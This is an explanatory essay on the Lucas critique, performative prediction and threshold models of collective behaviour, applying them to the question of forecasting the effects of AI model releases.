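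One of his exceptions is a temporary surcharge on income tax. Suppose a household takes home £100 and spends £90, and a surcharge cuts its take-home pay to £95 for a year. The household knows the cut won't last, so it goes on spending nearly £90. The share of take-home pay it spends jumps from 90 per cent to almost 95 per cent as soon as the surcharge begins.

Lucas also linked predictability to openness. When a government changes policy through a string of unexplained decisions, people notice the change gradually and mistake much of it for noise. Their behaviour then shifts slowly, if it settles at all, and nobody can forecast the result. When a government announces a clear rule, behaviour may shift at once, but economists have some hope of predicting how. It is therefore hard to get a response that is both slow and predictable, because the secrecy that slows it also makes it harder to forecast.

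The size of the effect is also an open empirical question, since θ might depend on λ so weakly that nobody would notice.

### Did the old models break?

American monetary policy provides a test of the critique, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, appears to have changed its rule for setting interest rates around 1980. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, cites an estimate that the Federal Reserve raised rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987. Yet models of the kind Lucas criticised, which predict inflation and output from past values alone, often seemed to work as well as before.

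To see whether both findings could be true, Rudebusch simulated economies in which the critique was true by design. The people in them looked ahead, knew the central bank's rule, and recognised a new one immediately. Each run covered 120 quarters under one rule, then 120 under another. Rudebusch fitted a backward-looking model to the results and tested for a break at the known date, repeating this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules. The test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. It detected the real break in about 6 per cent of runs for the median combination, and in 15.8 per cent for the highest. When the economies were roughly twice as sensitive to interest rates as usual, which magnifies the effect of any rule, the maximum rose to 45.4 per cent.

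So a test that finds no break is weak evidence that none occurred. Rudebusch goes further and concludes that the breaks were too small to matter, because the fitted models differed little from one rule to another. But he made two choices that may have kept the breaks small. He left out changes in the central bank's inflation target, though he acknowledged that these would be an obvious case of Lucas's effect. The worked example involves such a change, with the slope staying the same and the whole line moving up. He also strengthened the weakest rules, because they would have made the simulated economies unstable. Lubik and Surico (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, kept a weak rule that allowed several different paths of inflation to fulfil people's expectations. They found that changing the rule altered both the backward-looking model's coefficients and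 the size of its errors.

Economists who accepted the critique proposed building models from people's tastes and from technology, which policy shouldn't affect, and including expectations explicitly. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested whether such forward-looking models were more stable than backward-looking ones. They fitted one backward-looking and two forward-looking models to US data from 1966 to 1997, and asked whether each fitted significantly better if its parameters could change in late 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed its procedures. If nothing had changed, an apparent break as large as the backward-looking model's would turn up 35 per cent of the time. The figure was less than one in a trillion for the simpler forward-looking model and 0.15 per cent for a version with persistent shocks. When they estimated the date of the break from the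 data, the backward-looking model also proved unstable, with a figure of 1.9 per cent. When they also tested the central bank's rule for a break, no model was stable.

These results count against the remedy more than against the critique. The simplest forward-looking model fitted the data badly from the start, and before 1979 its predictions of inflation tended to fall when actual inflation rose. Estrella and Fuhrer point out that a model may also be unstable if it misdescribes how people form expectations. They also traced the simplest model's failure entirely to shifts in the average levels of inflation and output, the kind of change that Rudebusch left out.

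The dispute remains open. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, contrasts Rudebusch's verdict with that of the economist Jesper Lindé, who found that a common test can't detect the effect Lucas described in small samples. Tests can also reveal instability only under policy changes that have already happened. Vansteenberghe also describes research that seems to show this effect, because the Phillips curve in the data flattened as central banks became better at stabilising inflation. This illustrates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. If a central bank prevents every rise in inflation, the data will stop showing the link between unemployment and inflation, even if the link still exists.

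### Modest policy interventions

Central banks have to set interest rates every few weeks, whether or not the dispute is settled. In *Modest Policy Interventions*, Leeper and Zha (2002) asked which decisions are small enough that an old model can still predict their effects.

In their theory, the policymaker switches between two regimes, with money growing by about 3 per cent a year in one and 13 per cent in the other. The public sees how fast money grows but not which regime is in force, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. A policy surprise has a direct effect, which an old model can predict. If people conclude that the regime has changed, the surprise also has an expectations effect, which is the one Lucas warned about.

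Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if its direct effects are not unusually large by past standards. Let ε₁ to ε_K be the policy surprises in K successive months, measured in standard deviations of past surprises. Let C_s be the effect of a surprise of one standard deviation on some variable, such as prices, s months later. Their modesty statistic is

η* = (C₀ε_K + C₁ε_(K−1) + … + C_(K−1)ε₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_(K−1)²)

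The numerator is the predicted effect after K months, and the denominator is the typical size of that effect when surprises come at random. The intervention is modest if η* lies between −2 and 2, as it would for about 95 per cent of random sequences.

A policy surprise matters more the longer it is repeated, because repeated surprises add up instead of partly cancelling as random ones do. If each surprise has the same lasting effect, a surprise of size ε repeated for K months gives η* = ε√K. At half a standard deviation a month, policy reaches the limit of η* = 2 after 16 months.

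In one simulation, Leeper and Zha repeated a surprise of two-thirds of a standard deviation for 48 months. The statistic reached 4.53 for prices and 3.45 for output. The public's confidence that the low-growth regime was still in force fell from 98 to 4 per cent, and the expectations effect cancelled almost the whole gain in output. In another simulation, they concentrated the same total surprise in the first four months. By month 48 the effect on output had nearly died away, and the statistic for output was only 0.22. Yet the public had become nearly certain during those four months that the regime had changed, and then reversed that belief. A policy can therefore count as modest over four years even if beliefs swing from one extreme to the other within months. That rating would do little to reassure an operator who also needs a few months to make corrections.

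How much the regimes differ also matters. When money growth averaged 6.4 per cent in one regime and 9.4 per cent in the other, the same surprises had almost no expectations effect.

Leeper and Zha then estimated a model on US data from January 1959 to September 1998. They calculated the statistic over a 48-month horizon for decisions the Federal Reserve might have considered.

| Policy | Output | Prices | Unemployment |
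|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the interest rate at 8.20% for four years from September 1990 | −7.09 | −4.51 | 6.69 |
| Actual path of the rate, October 1990 to January 1991 | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Higher rates over the same four months | −0.69 | −1.49 | 0.04 |
| Actual path of the rate, February to May 1994 | −0.28 | −0.53 | 0.07 |
| All surprises that occurred, February 1990 to January 1994 | −1.96 | −1.76 | 1.94 |

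The routine decisions are well inside the limit, so on this account they would have left beliefs about the regime unchanged. They still affected the economy in the model, where higher rates in late 1990 made a recession in 1991 more likely than not, and the actual path halved that probability. The last row is less reassuring because four years of surprises added up to almost 2. Leeper and Zha concede that beliefs may have shifted towards a stricter regime by then, but they trusted their forecasts because the estimated responses had hardly changed.

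The statistic can also mislead. If people already believe the other regime is in force, a run of small surprises can change their minds while η* stays near 1. Leeper and Zha set aside credible announcements, which could change beliefs even if they had little direct effect. Economists still use the argument for small interventions, as *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) does, while accepting that people would notice if surprises departed systematically from the usual pattern. Leeper answered "I don't think we know a lot" when Haltom (2015) asked him, in *Eric Leeper*, how far policy can stray before beliefs change.

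### An AI release as a change of policy

A developer who uses pre-release evidence to predict harm after release is in the planner's position. The policy is the decision to release a particular model on particular terms, including who may use it and with what safeguards. The agents are the people who may react, such as users, attackers, competitors, investors and officials. The estimated relationship is between what testers measured, such as how often the model gives dangerous answers to a fixed set of requests, and the harm that follows. This relationship depends on what people ask for, how much they trust the answers and how hard they try to get round the safeguards, all of which the release can change.

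Someone might object that most releases are modest interventions, because developers bring out new versions every few months, most are only somewhat better than the last, and users carry on much as before. Some evidence supports this. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes replaying users' past conversations with a new model and counting how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on four GPT-5 series models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their estimates before looking at real usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92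 per cent of the time. In such cases the method also beat a baseline from previous production data in 8 of 11 comparisons, though coin flips would do that well about one time in nine. OpenAI found that conversations from WildChat, a public collection, also gave surprisingly accurate predictions.

This method uses past user messages, so it would have failed if users had quickly started asking for very different things. Its success suggests that, for these releases and these kinds of misbehaviour, ordinary users didn't change their requests much in response.

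But these are averages over ordinary traffic, so they barely reflect a few skilled attackers, and they measure what the models do rather than the harm that results. The four models also came from one developer's series, so this is close to what Lucas called short-term forecasting. Rudebusch also warns that an economic model that held up under past policy changes may not suit a policy outside historical experience. Publishing a powerful AI model for anyone to download, when only a few firms could use a comparable one before, would be such a policy.

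Nobody can yet compute η* for a release either. Leeper and Zha had 477 months of data, in which interest rates went up and down many times. AI developers have a few years of releases, nearly all of them towards more capable systems. By the ε√K rule, many small steps in one direction can add up to an immodest total, so gradual release isn't necessarily modest. Releases also usually come with announcements, test scores and press coverage, a case Leeper and Zha set aside. If the developer describes the changes on launch day, an attacker doesn't need to infer them from months of noisy data.

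The objection is probably right about most upgrades to existing products when each is considered on its own over a few months. It is much weaker for the first release of a new kind of system and for the combined effect of many upgrades.

### Simulated populations

Forecasts of AI's wider effects face the same difficulty. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated people follow fixed rules, which invites the Lucas critique. Nobody in the model invests because they expect AI profits, or acts before an announced tax takes effect. The model does let the foreign owner of the profits choose where to declare them, and that one response mattered enough that a rule against tax avoidance had to be added.

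One possible way out is to simulate people with language models instead of fixed behavioural rules. Manning and Horton (2026) suggest in a footnote to *General Social Agents* that these simulated people are less susceptible to the critique, "if at all". A conventional model uses responses specified in advance, whereas a language model can read a description of a new policy and reason about what to do.

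Manning and Horton started with fewer than 200 human choices in a two-player game. Each player asks for 11 to 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one shekel less than the other player. Manning and Horton told copies of the language model GPT-4o to reason different numbers of steps ahead, and found the mixture of instructions that best matched the human choices. They then defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play them. In the average game, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o gave them without instructions, and 1.38 times the probability implied by a standard game-theoretic equilibrium.

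This is a real success in predicting behaviour under unfamiliar rules. But the players were new to their games, and much of Lucas's problem concerns what people do after they have learned how a policy works and how others respond to it. Manning and Horton also claim a statistical guarantee only for a family of settings defined in advance, and reactions to a new AI system may not belong to any such family.

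To escape the critique, a simulated population would have to make decisions in a way that stays accurate under the new policy, as Lucas required of any model. Its mixture of one-step and two-step reasoners, for instance, would have to match that of people who had gained experience or were playing for higher stakes. The simulated people would also have to learn of a change when real people do and revise their beliefs about one another equally fast. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated agents fear losses less than people do and discount the future more heavily, which is one reason to doubt that they would meet these requirements. Such a population would probably react too little to a policy announced for next year, and so miss some of the responses that occur before the policy takes effect.

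*LLM Economist* (2025) has simulated workers vote periodically on who sets their taxes, and claims that this mitigates the critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. But the critique was that modellers didn't know how people would respond to new rules, and letting simulated workers vote doesn't make their responses any more like those of real workers. A better test would be to record a simulated population's forecast of the public reaction before each AI model release, as OpenAI did with its estimates for GPT-5.4, and to compare forecasts with outcomes until the record included some releases that had surprised everyone.

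## Performative prediction: models that change the data they predict

Lucas was concerned with governments that change their policies, but a predictive model can make its own forecasts wrong even when policy stays the same, because people act on what it predicts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy it described, so theory and statistics alone could never make forecasting work. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, replied by showing that a public forecast can come true despite people's reactions to it, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

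When a forecast and the outcome it causes are both numbers between 0 and 1, the graph of outcome against forecast lies in a square. If the graph has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast, so at least one forecast is correct once published. A graph with a jump can miss the diagonal, and then every forecast is wrong once published.

An earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), founded the field. It extended the question from one public forecast to models that make a separate prediction for each person.

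### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ now stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D gives, for each deployed model θ, the data D(θ) that the world then produces. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

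A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ), the data that θ produces. A developer who retrains on those data gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it produces.

Suppose a video site predicts whether visitors will watch a film. Half the visitors are fans of the genre, and the site displays the film more prominently to people it expects to watch. Left alone, 70 per cent of the fans would watch and 30 per cent of the others. The model forecasts 50 per cent plus θ for fans and 50 per cent minus θ for the rest, and the change in prominence moves each group's rate a further fifth of θ away from 50 per cent. (Perdomo and colleagues use the same arithmetic for a biased coin.)

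A model trained on the old data forecasts that 70 per cent of fans will watch, but once the site uses it, 74 per cent do. Retraining raises the forecast to 74 per cent, 74.8 per cent then watch, and with further retraining both figures settle at 75 per cent. This stable model forecasts correctly, but the optimal model has a lower mean squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though it forecasts that about 83 per cent of fans will watch and only 77 per cent do. Its error is lower because exaggerated forecasts push visitors into habits that are easier to predict.

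Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning, or fitting the present data well, and steering, or influencing people so that their data become easier to fit. A developer who minimises performative risk therefore has a reason to steer. Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, the developer only has to retrain on current data and see whether the model changes, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how people would have responded to every other model.

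### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models' parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if each were a heap of soil. The inequality is the Lipschitz condition for the distribution map, meaning that the data distribution changes by at most ε times as much as the model's parameters.

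Their theorem also puts two conditions on the loss. It must be smooth, so that changing a data point changes the slope of the loss by at most β times as much. And it must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ, like a bowl without a flat bottom. Let

ρ = εβ/γ

If ρ is below 1, repeated retraining on the latest data converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

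To see why, take two models a distance of 1 apart. Their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ, so the two models are at most ρ = εβ/γ apart after one round of retraining, at most ρ² after two, and so on. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to the stable model by a factor of about 1,000. With ρ = 0.99, the theorem guarantees the same reduction only after almost 700 rounds.

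In a simple example, the model is a single number, θ, and the average outcome is 1 + εθ. The developer minimises squared error, so each retraining sets θ to the average outcome under the previous model. Here β/γ is 1, so ρ equals ε. The table starts from θ = 1.

| Retrainings | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.99 | ε = 1.01 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.97 | 3.03 | 3.64 |
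| 5 | 1.97 | 5.85 | 6.15 | 9.93 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10.5 | 11.6 | 32.2 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 40.1 | 66.1 | about 55,000 |

With ε = 0.5, the model settles at 2, where prediction and outcome agree. With ε = 1.2, each correction to the prediction raises the outcome by more than the correction itself, so the predictions keep growing. The middle columns would worry an operator more, because their values differ by only about a tenth after ten retrainings, though the first will level off at 100 and the second never will. With noisy data, the operator might not discover which side of the threshold the system was on until the predictions had grown a great deal.

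Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if any of its conditions is missing. For instance, if the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, retraining can alternate forever between the two most extreme models, however weakly people respond.

Several developers can also share an environment, as when rival navigation apps send drivers down the same roads. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite earlier work showing that retraining still converges for all the developers if the square root of the sum of their squared ρ's is below 1. Eleven developers with ρ = 0.3 each meet this condition, but adding a twelfth breaks it. Retraining may still converge with twelve, but it is no longer guaranteed to, and no developer could tell this from its own ρ alone.

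### A cutoff, and no stable model

The theorem requires a finite ε, and no finite ε exists if the outcome jumps even once as the prediction changes. Suppose a water company publishes θ, its estimate of the chance that a reservoir will run dry over the summer. If θ is above 1/2, the council bans hosepipes and the reservoir lasts. Otherwise, people water their gardens and the reservoir runs dry. If 1 stands for a dry reservoir and 0 for one that lasts, the outcome is 1 for θ up to 1/2 and 0 above it.

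If the first model forecasts 0, the reservoir runs dry, so the retrained model forecasts 1. The council then imposes a ban, the reservoir lasts, and the next model forecasts 0. The forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1 with each retraining, and each is as wrong as possible. No stable model exists, because any forecast up to 1/2 produces data for which the best forecast is 1, and any forecast above 1/2 produces data for which the best forecast is 0. Perdomo and colleagues devised this example (without the reservoir) to show that some limit on the distribution map is necessary.

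Real responses can jump in the same way because many decisions are yes or no, such as whether a doctor treats a patient or a bank grants a loan. If the decision depends on whether a score passes a cutoff, a tiny change in the model can move someone across it, and that person's prospects then change by the whole effect of the treatment or loan. Farina and Perdomo conclude that cutoffs make the distribution map discontinuous. That is right for one person or a group who share a score, but in a large population with widely spread scores, a small change in the model moves few people across the cutoff, so the total effect can change smoothly.

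The evidence Farina and Perdomo cite for a jump comes from Wisconsin, where the state education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labeled pupils high risk if the estimate plus an error margin, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785, low risk if the estimate minus the margin was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it.

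A high-risk label is supposed to get the pupil help that makes the prediction wrong. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested whether it did in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just on either side of a cutoff score. These pupils are nearly alike, so if their chances would otherwise vary smoothly with the score, a jump in outcomes at the cutoff is evidence that the label had an effect. They included pupils within 0.01 of each cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

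| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that there was no effect. The result therefore supports the idea that cutoffs can cause jumps, but does not establish that one occurred in Wisconsin. Farina and Perdomo describe the jump more firmly. The weak result may reflect what schools did with the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did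 not systematically record what they did.

The Wisconsin case gives clearer evidence about how long correction takes. The department trained a new model every year, but could only use pupils old enough for their graduation outcomes to be known. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 therefore learned from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. In the theory, retraining uses the world's response to the current model, but the newest response available in Wisconsin was five years old.

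A cutoff can also hide the data that would correct the model, as blocking payments does in fraud detection. A bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. The model has a single weight, which raises the scores of one type of applicant and lowers those of a second type, who make up nine in ten applicants. With full data, the best weight is zero. But once the weight is above zero, the bank accepts only the first type and sees all of them repay, so each retraining sets the weight as high as allowed. The error can be as large as the range of allowed models, even though nobody in the example reacts to the model.

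The proposed remedy is to assume the worst about rejected applicants, within limits the lender can justify. In a simulated lending market, models retrained this way stayed close to those trained on complete data. The method's reliability depends on those limits, which are hard to set because a bank knows least about the people it has never lent to.

### How hard a stable model is to find

If the response is continuous but strong, a stable model may exist even though retraining does not reach it. In the one-number case with ε = 1.2, the model θ = −5 is stable, since 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5. Retraining from 1 moves away from it, but a developer who knew the response was a straight line could find it from two deployments by drawing the line through the two results. This suggests a cleverer method might always succeed where retraining fails.

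In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed that this hope is probably misplaced for models with many parameters. Once ρ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Such an equilibrium always exists, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model.

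The margin shrinks as the developer wants more precision. On the paper's scale, if the developer wants a model within 0.001 of stable, the hard cases already appear at a ρ of about 1.07. Efficient methods exist when ρ is still closer to 1. A second result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about computation. In the worst case, a developer who learns about the world only by deploying models and retraining needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

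These statements describe the worst case. Some strong responses are easy to handle, as the one-number example shows, but a developer rarely knows in advance which kind to expect.

A developer can bring ρ below 1 by making the loss more sharply curved, usually by adding a penalty for large parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the desirable stable models. In the one-number case with ε = 1.2, adding a penalty of θ² makes retraining converge to θ = 1.25. The average outcome is then 2.5, so the model keeps predicting half the average outcome, an error that the penalized loss tolerates.

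Conformal prediction's error bars also fail when the world responds strongly to the model. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) considers two worlds that respond almost identically to any given model. Both have a sensitivity of exactly 1, and with n observations their probabilities differ by at most 1/n. Yet the equilibrium, where the model and its data agree, is close to 1 in one world and close to 0 in the other. No algorithm can guarantee the promised hit rate in both worlds and still give an informative answer. In simulations with 5,000 or more observations, the algorithm gave the answer "0 or 1", which is always correct but uninformative, in over 99.7 per cent of runs.

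### Mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoided both obstacles by changing the definition of a solution. The developer keeps a list of models and picks one at random each time, instead of always using the same one. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

To build the list, the developer runs any no-regret algorithm and keeps every model it deploys. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. That model is a lower standard than the oracle in the slot-machine problem. An algorithm has no regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. Gradient descent, the standard method of training by small downhill steps, has this property for convex losses with suitable step sizes. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, also has it if the loss is strongly convex.

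The proof relies on the fact that no-regret guarantees hold even if an adversary picks each round's data after seeing the model, so they also hold if the public's response determines the data. An average over the rounds equals an average over the mixture, apart from sampling noise that cancels out in expectation. The mixture's distance from stability is therefore at most the average regret. The argument doesn't limit how people respond, so the result covers jumps, cutoffs and values of ρ far above 1. It also covers any number of developers if each runs a no-regret algorithm.

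This looks like the refutation that the first premise of the case against smooth change invited, a guarantee that holds without any bound on the world's response. What it guarantees becomes clear at the reservoir. Suppose the company again starts from a forecast of 0 but retrains on all past summers, so that each forecast is the share of summers in which the reservoir ran dry. The forecasts go

0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

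In the long run, half of the forecasts are exactly 1/2 and half are just above it, on opposite sides of the cutoff. The squared error of each approaches 0.25. The reservoir is dry every other summer in this record, so no fixed forecast would have had an average squared error below 0.25, and the mixture is therefore stable.

That is an improvement on simple retraining, whose squared error was 1 every time. But the forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss, and the town runs out of water every second year. The performatively optimal model is worse for the town, because it always forecasts 1/2, which has the lowest possible risk, 0.25, but leaves the reservoir dry every summer. A constant forecast of 0.51 has a slightly higher risk, 0.26, and the reservoir never runs dry. Because the loss function measures accuracy, an accurate forecast of a disaster can score better than a false alarm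 that prevents it.

A developer who cared about the water could include it in the loss. Stability would still be a weak guarantee, because it compares the mixture with other models on the data the mixture produced, not on the data those models would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Farina and Perdomo themselves point to constructed cases in which a stable solution has the highest performative risk.

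Like the regret bounds for slot machines, the guarantee covers only an average and assumes a limit on the loss from any round. For squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound for retraining on all past data allows a total regret of about 7.9 over 1,000 deployments, or an average of less than 0.008 per deployment. It therefore permits seven deployments with the largest possible error where the best fixed model would have made no error. In the reservoir example, the first two forecasts both have the largest possible error.

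### How many deployments it takes

No-regret methods may also need a great many deployments. In September 2026 Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, cut the number sharply. For a model with d parameters and a tolerance of δ, meaning that no other model may do better by more than δ, about

d × log(1/δ)

deployments suffice, again with no assumption about how people respond. Their algorithm deploys a model, measures on the resulting data which direction of change would reduce the loss, and uses the answer to cut away part of the space of possible models. After enough cuts, it calculates offline how often to use each of the models it has tried. If δ is at most 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case.

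The saving grows exponentially with the precision, but the number of deployments still grows with the size of the model. Leaving constants aside, a scoring formula with 40 weights and a tolerance of 0.01 needs about 180 deployments. Farina and Perdomo remark that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen a year. At that rate the search would take about five years. A school system that changes its model every summer would need about 180 years. A model with a billion parameters would need billions of deployments.

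The September paper also connects mixtures with the older theory. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture, weighted by how often the developer uses each one, gives a single stable model. This requires a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture, which the new algorithm provides. The developer therefore only needs to randomise when the response is strong or has jumps.

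Finally, the guarantee assumes nothing about how people respond, but it does require the loss to be convex. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Like the low-stakes guarantee, this one therefore doesn't cover neural networks, including the large AI models whose release is most likely to provoke a strong response.

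### A world with no memory

The distribution map takes one input, the model now in use. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the environment therefore reacts to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. Under such a map, which researchers call stateless, deploying the same model in January and again in June must produce the same data, whatever happened in between.

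The most important consequence for safety is that, in a stateless theory, withdrawing a model always works. If a release goes badly, the developer can restore the previous model, and the world goes back to how it was. The theory therefore excludes cases in which correction comes too late. It also excludes anything people do in anticipation of a release, since its only input is the model already in use.

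Stateful versions let the data depend on earlier models. An early one, which Farina and Perdomo attribute to Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, blends the old response with the new:

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ)

Dₜ is the data in round t, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the world adjusts. Suppose α is 0.2 and the world has fully adapted to a harmful model before the developer withdraws it. 80 per cent of the model's effect remains after one round, and 11 per cent after ten. Correction time now includes both the time the developer takes to act and the time the world takes to recover. The formula still assumes that every effect eventually fades, at a steady rate.

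In their first paper, Farina and Perdomo drop that assumption too. They let each round's data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models, and prove that a no-regret algorithm still produces a stable sequence of models, one whose average loss over the whole run is at most slightly higher than that of the best single model on the same data.

The words "on the same data" matter more here than in the stateless case. Suppose thieves learn a technique from the first release of a fraud filter and use it forever. Every later version of the filter is then tested against that technique, and so is the fixed model used for comparison, even if the thieves would never have learned the technique had the retailer deployed that model from the start. The sequence is stable if the later versions perform about as well against the thieves as any fixed model could. The harm from the thieves having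 learned the technique cancels out because it is counted on both sides of the comparison.

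## How gradual causes can produce sudden responses

In the reservoir example, the outcome jumped because one council acted at one cutoff. Most responses to an AI system come from many people, each of whom has little effect alone. Their combined response can also jump, rather than change smoothly, if people wait for one another, if a society's stable state disappears, if conditions change faster than the society can adjust, or if many decisions come from one source.

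### People who wait for one another

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

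If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

The model applies when people face a yes-or-no choice and what they gain or lose by saying yes depends on how many others have done so. Granovetter's examples include strikes, migration and the adoption of new products. A bank deciding whether to let an AI system approve loans could be in the same position if its managers don't want to be the only ones to blame for a mistake. A large cascade also requires thresholds close enough together that each group of joiners brings in the next.

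Cascades are hard to predict from past events. Suppose a city's population has the first crowd's mix of thresholds, and each gathering draws 100 people at random. Granovetter calculates a 37 per cent chance that nobody with threshold 0 turns up, and a 14 per cent chance that one such person does but nobody with threshold 1. Just over half of gatherings therefore end with at most one rioter, so a gathering that stays quiet is weak evidence about whether the next one will.

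Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals act makes small changes in a group's make-up matter less and the outcome easier to predict. In the altered crowd, for instance, if one of the two people with threshold 2 joins at random, everyone else follows, so the more predictable outcome is still a riot of 100.

The first crowd's riot grows smoothly over time, by exactly one person per round, but the final outcome jumps when the crowd's make-up changes slightly. In the terms used earlier, similar systems respond very differently even though the rate of change is bounded. The police have more than three months to act if a round takes a day, but less than two minutes if it takes a second.

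### A resting state that disappears

Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation grows, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2.

To see why, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If a share r is rioting now, F(r) will be rioting in the next round, so the riot's size holds steady only where F(r) = r. When thresholds follow a narrow bell curve, this happens at three levels. The low and high levels are stable, while the middle one is a tipping level, from which a small push sends the crowd up or down. As the spread of thresholds grows, the low level and the tipping level move together, merge and vanish, which mathematicians call a fold. The only remaining steady level is then near 100 percent, and the crowd moves there even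 though no one's preferences have changed dramatically.

The same model shows why reversing the cause may not reverse the effect. The table gives the number of people taking part, calculated from Granovetter's equation, as the mean threshold changes slowly and the spread stays at 12.2. The mean might change this way if joining became gradually safer or riskier. The calculation assumes that people leave when the number of participants falls below their threshold.

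| Mean threshold | If few were taking part before | If nearly all were taking part before |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 0 | 0 |
| 74 | 0 | 97 |
| 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 | 1 | 100 |
| 26 | 3 | 100 |
| 24 | 100 | 100 |

As the mean falls from 76 to 26, almost no one joins. When it falls two more points, to 24, everyone joins. Raising the mean back to 26 then has no effect, and the crowd disperses only when the mean rises past 75. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

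In *Critical Transitions in Nature and Society*, Scheffer (2009) applies the same picture to lakes. Water plants keep a lake clear, and clear water lets through the light they need. Added nutrients cloud the water until the plants can no longer survive, and the lake turns murky. Bringing the nutrients back down to the level at which the lake turned isn't enough to restore the plants, because they now have to regrow in dark water.

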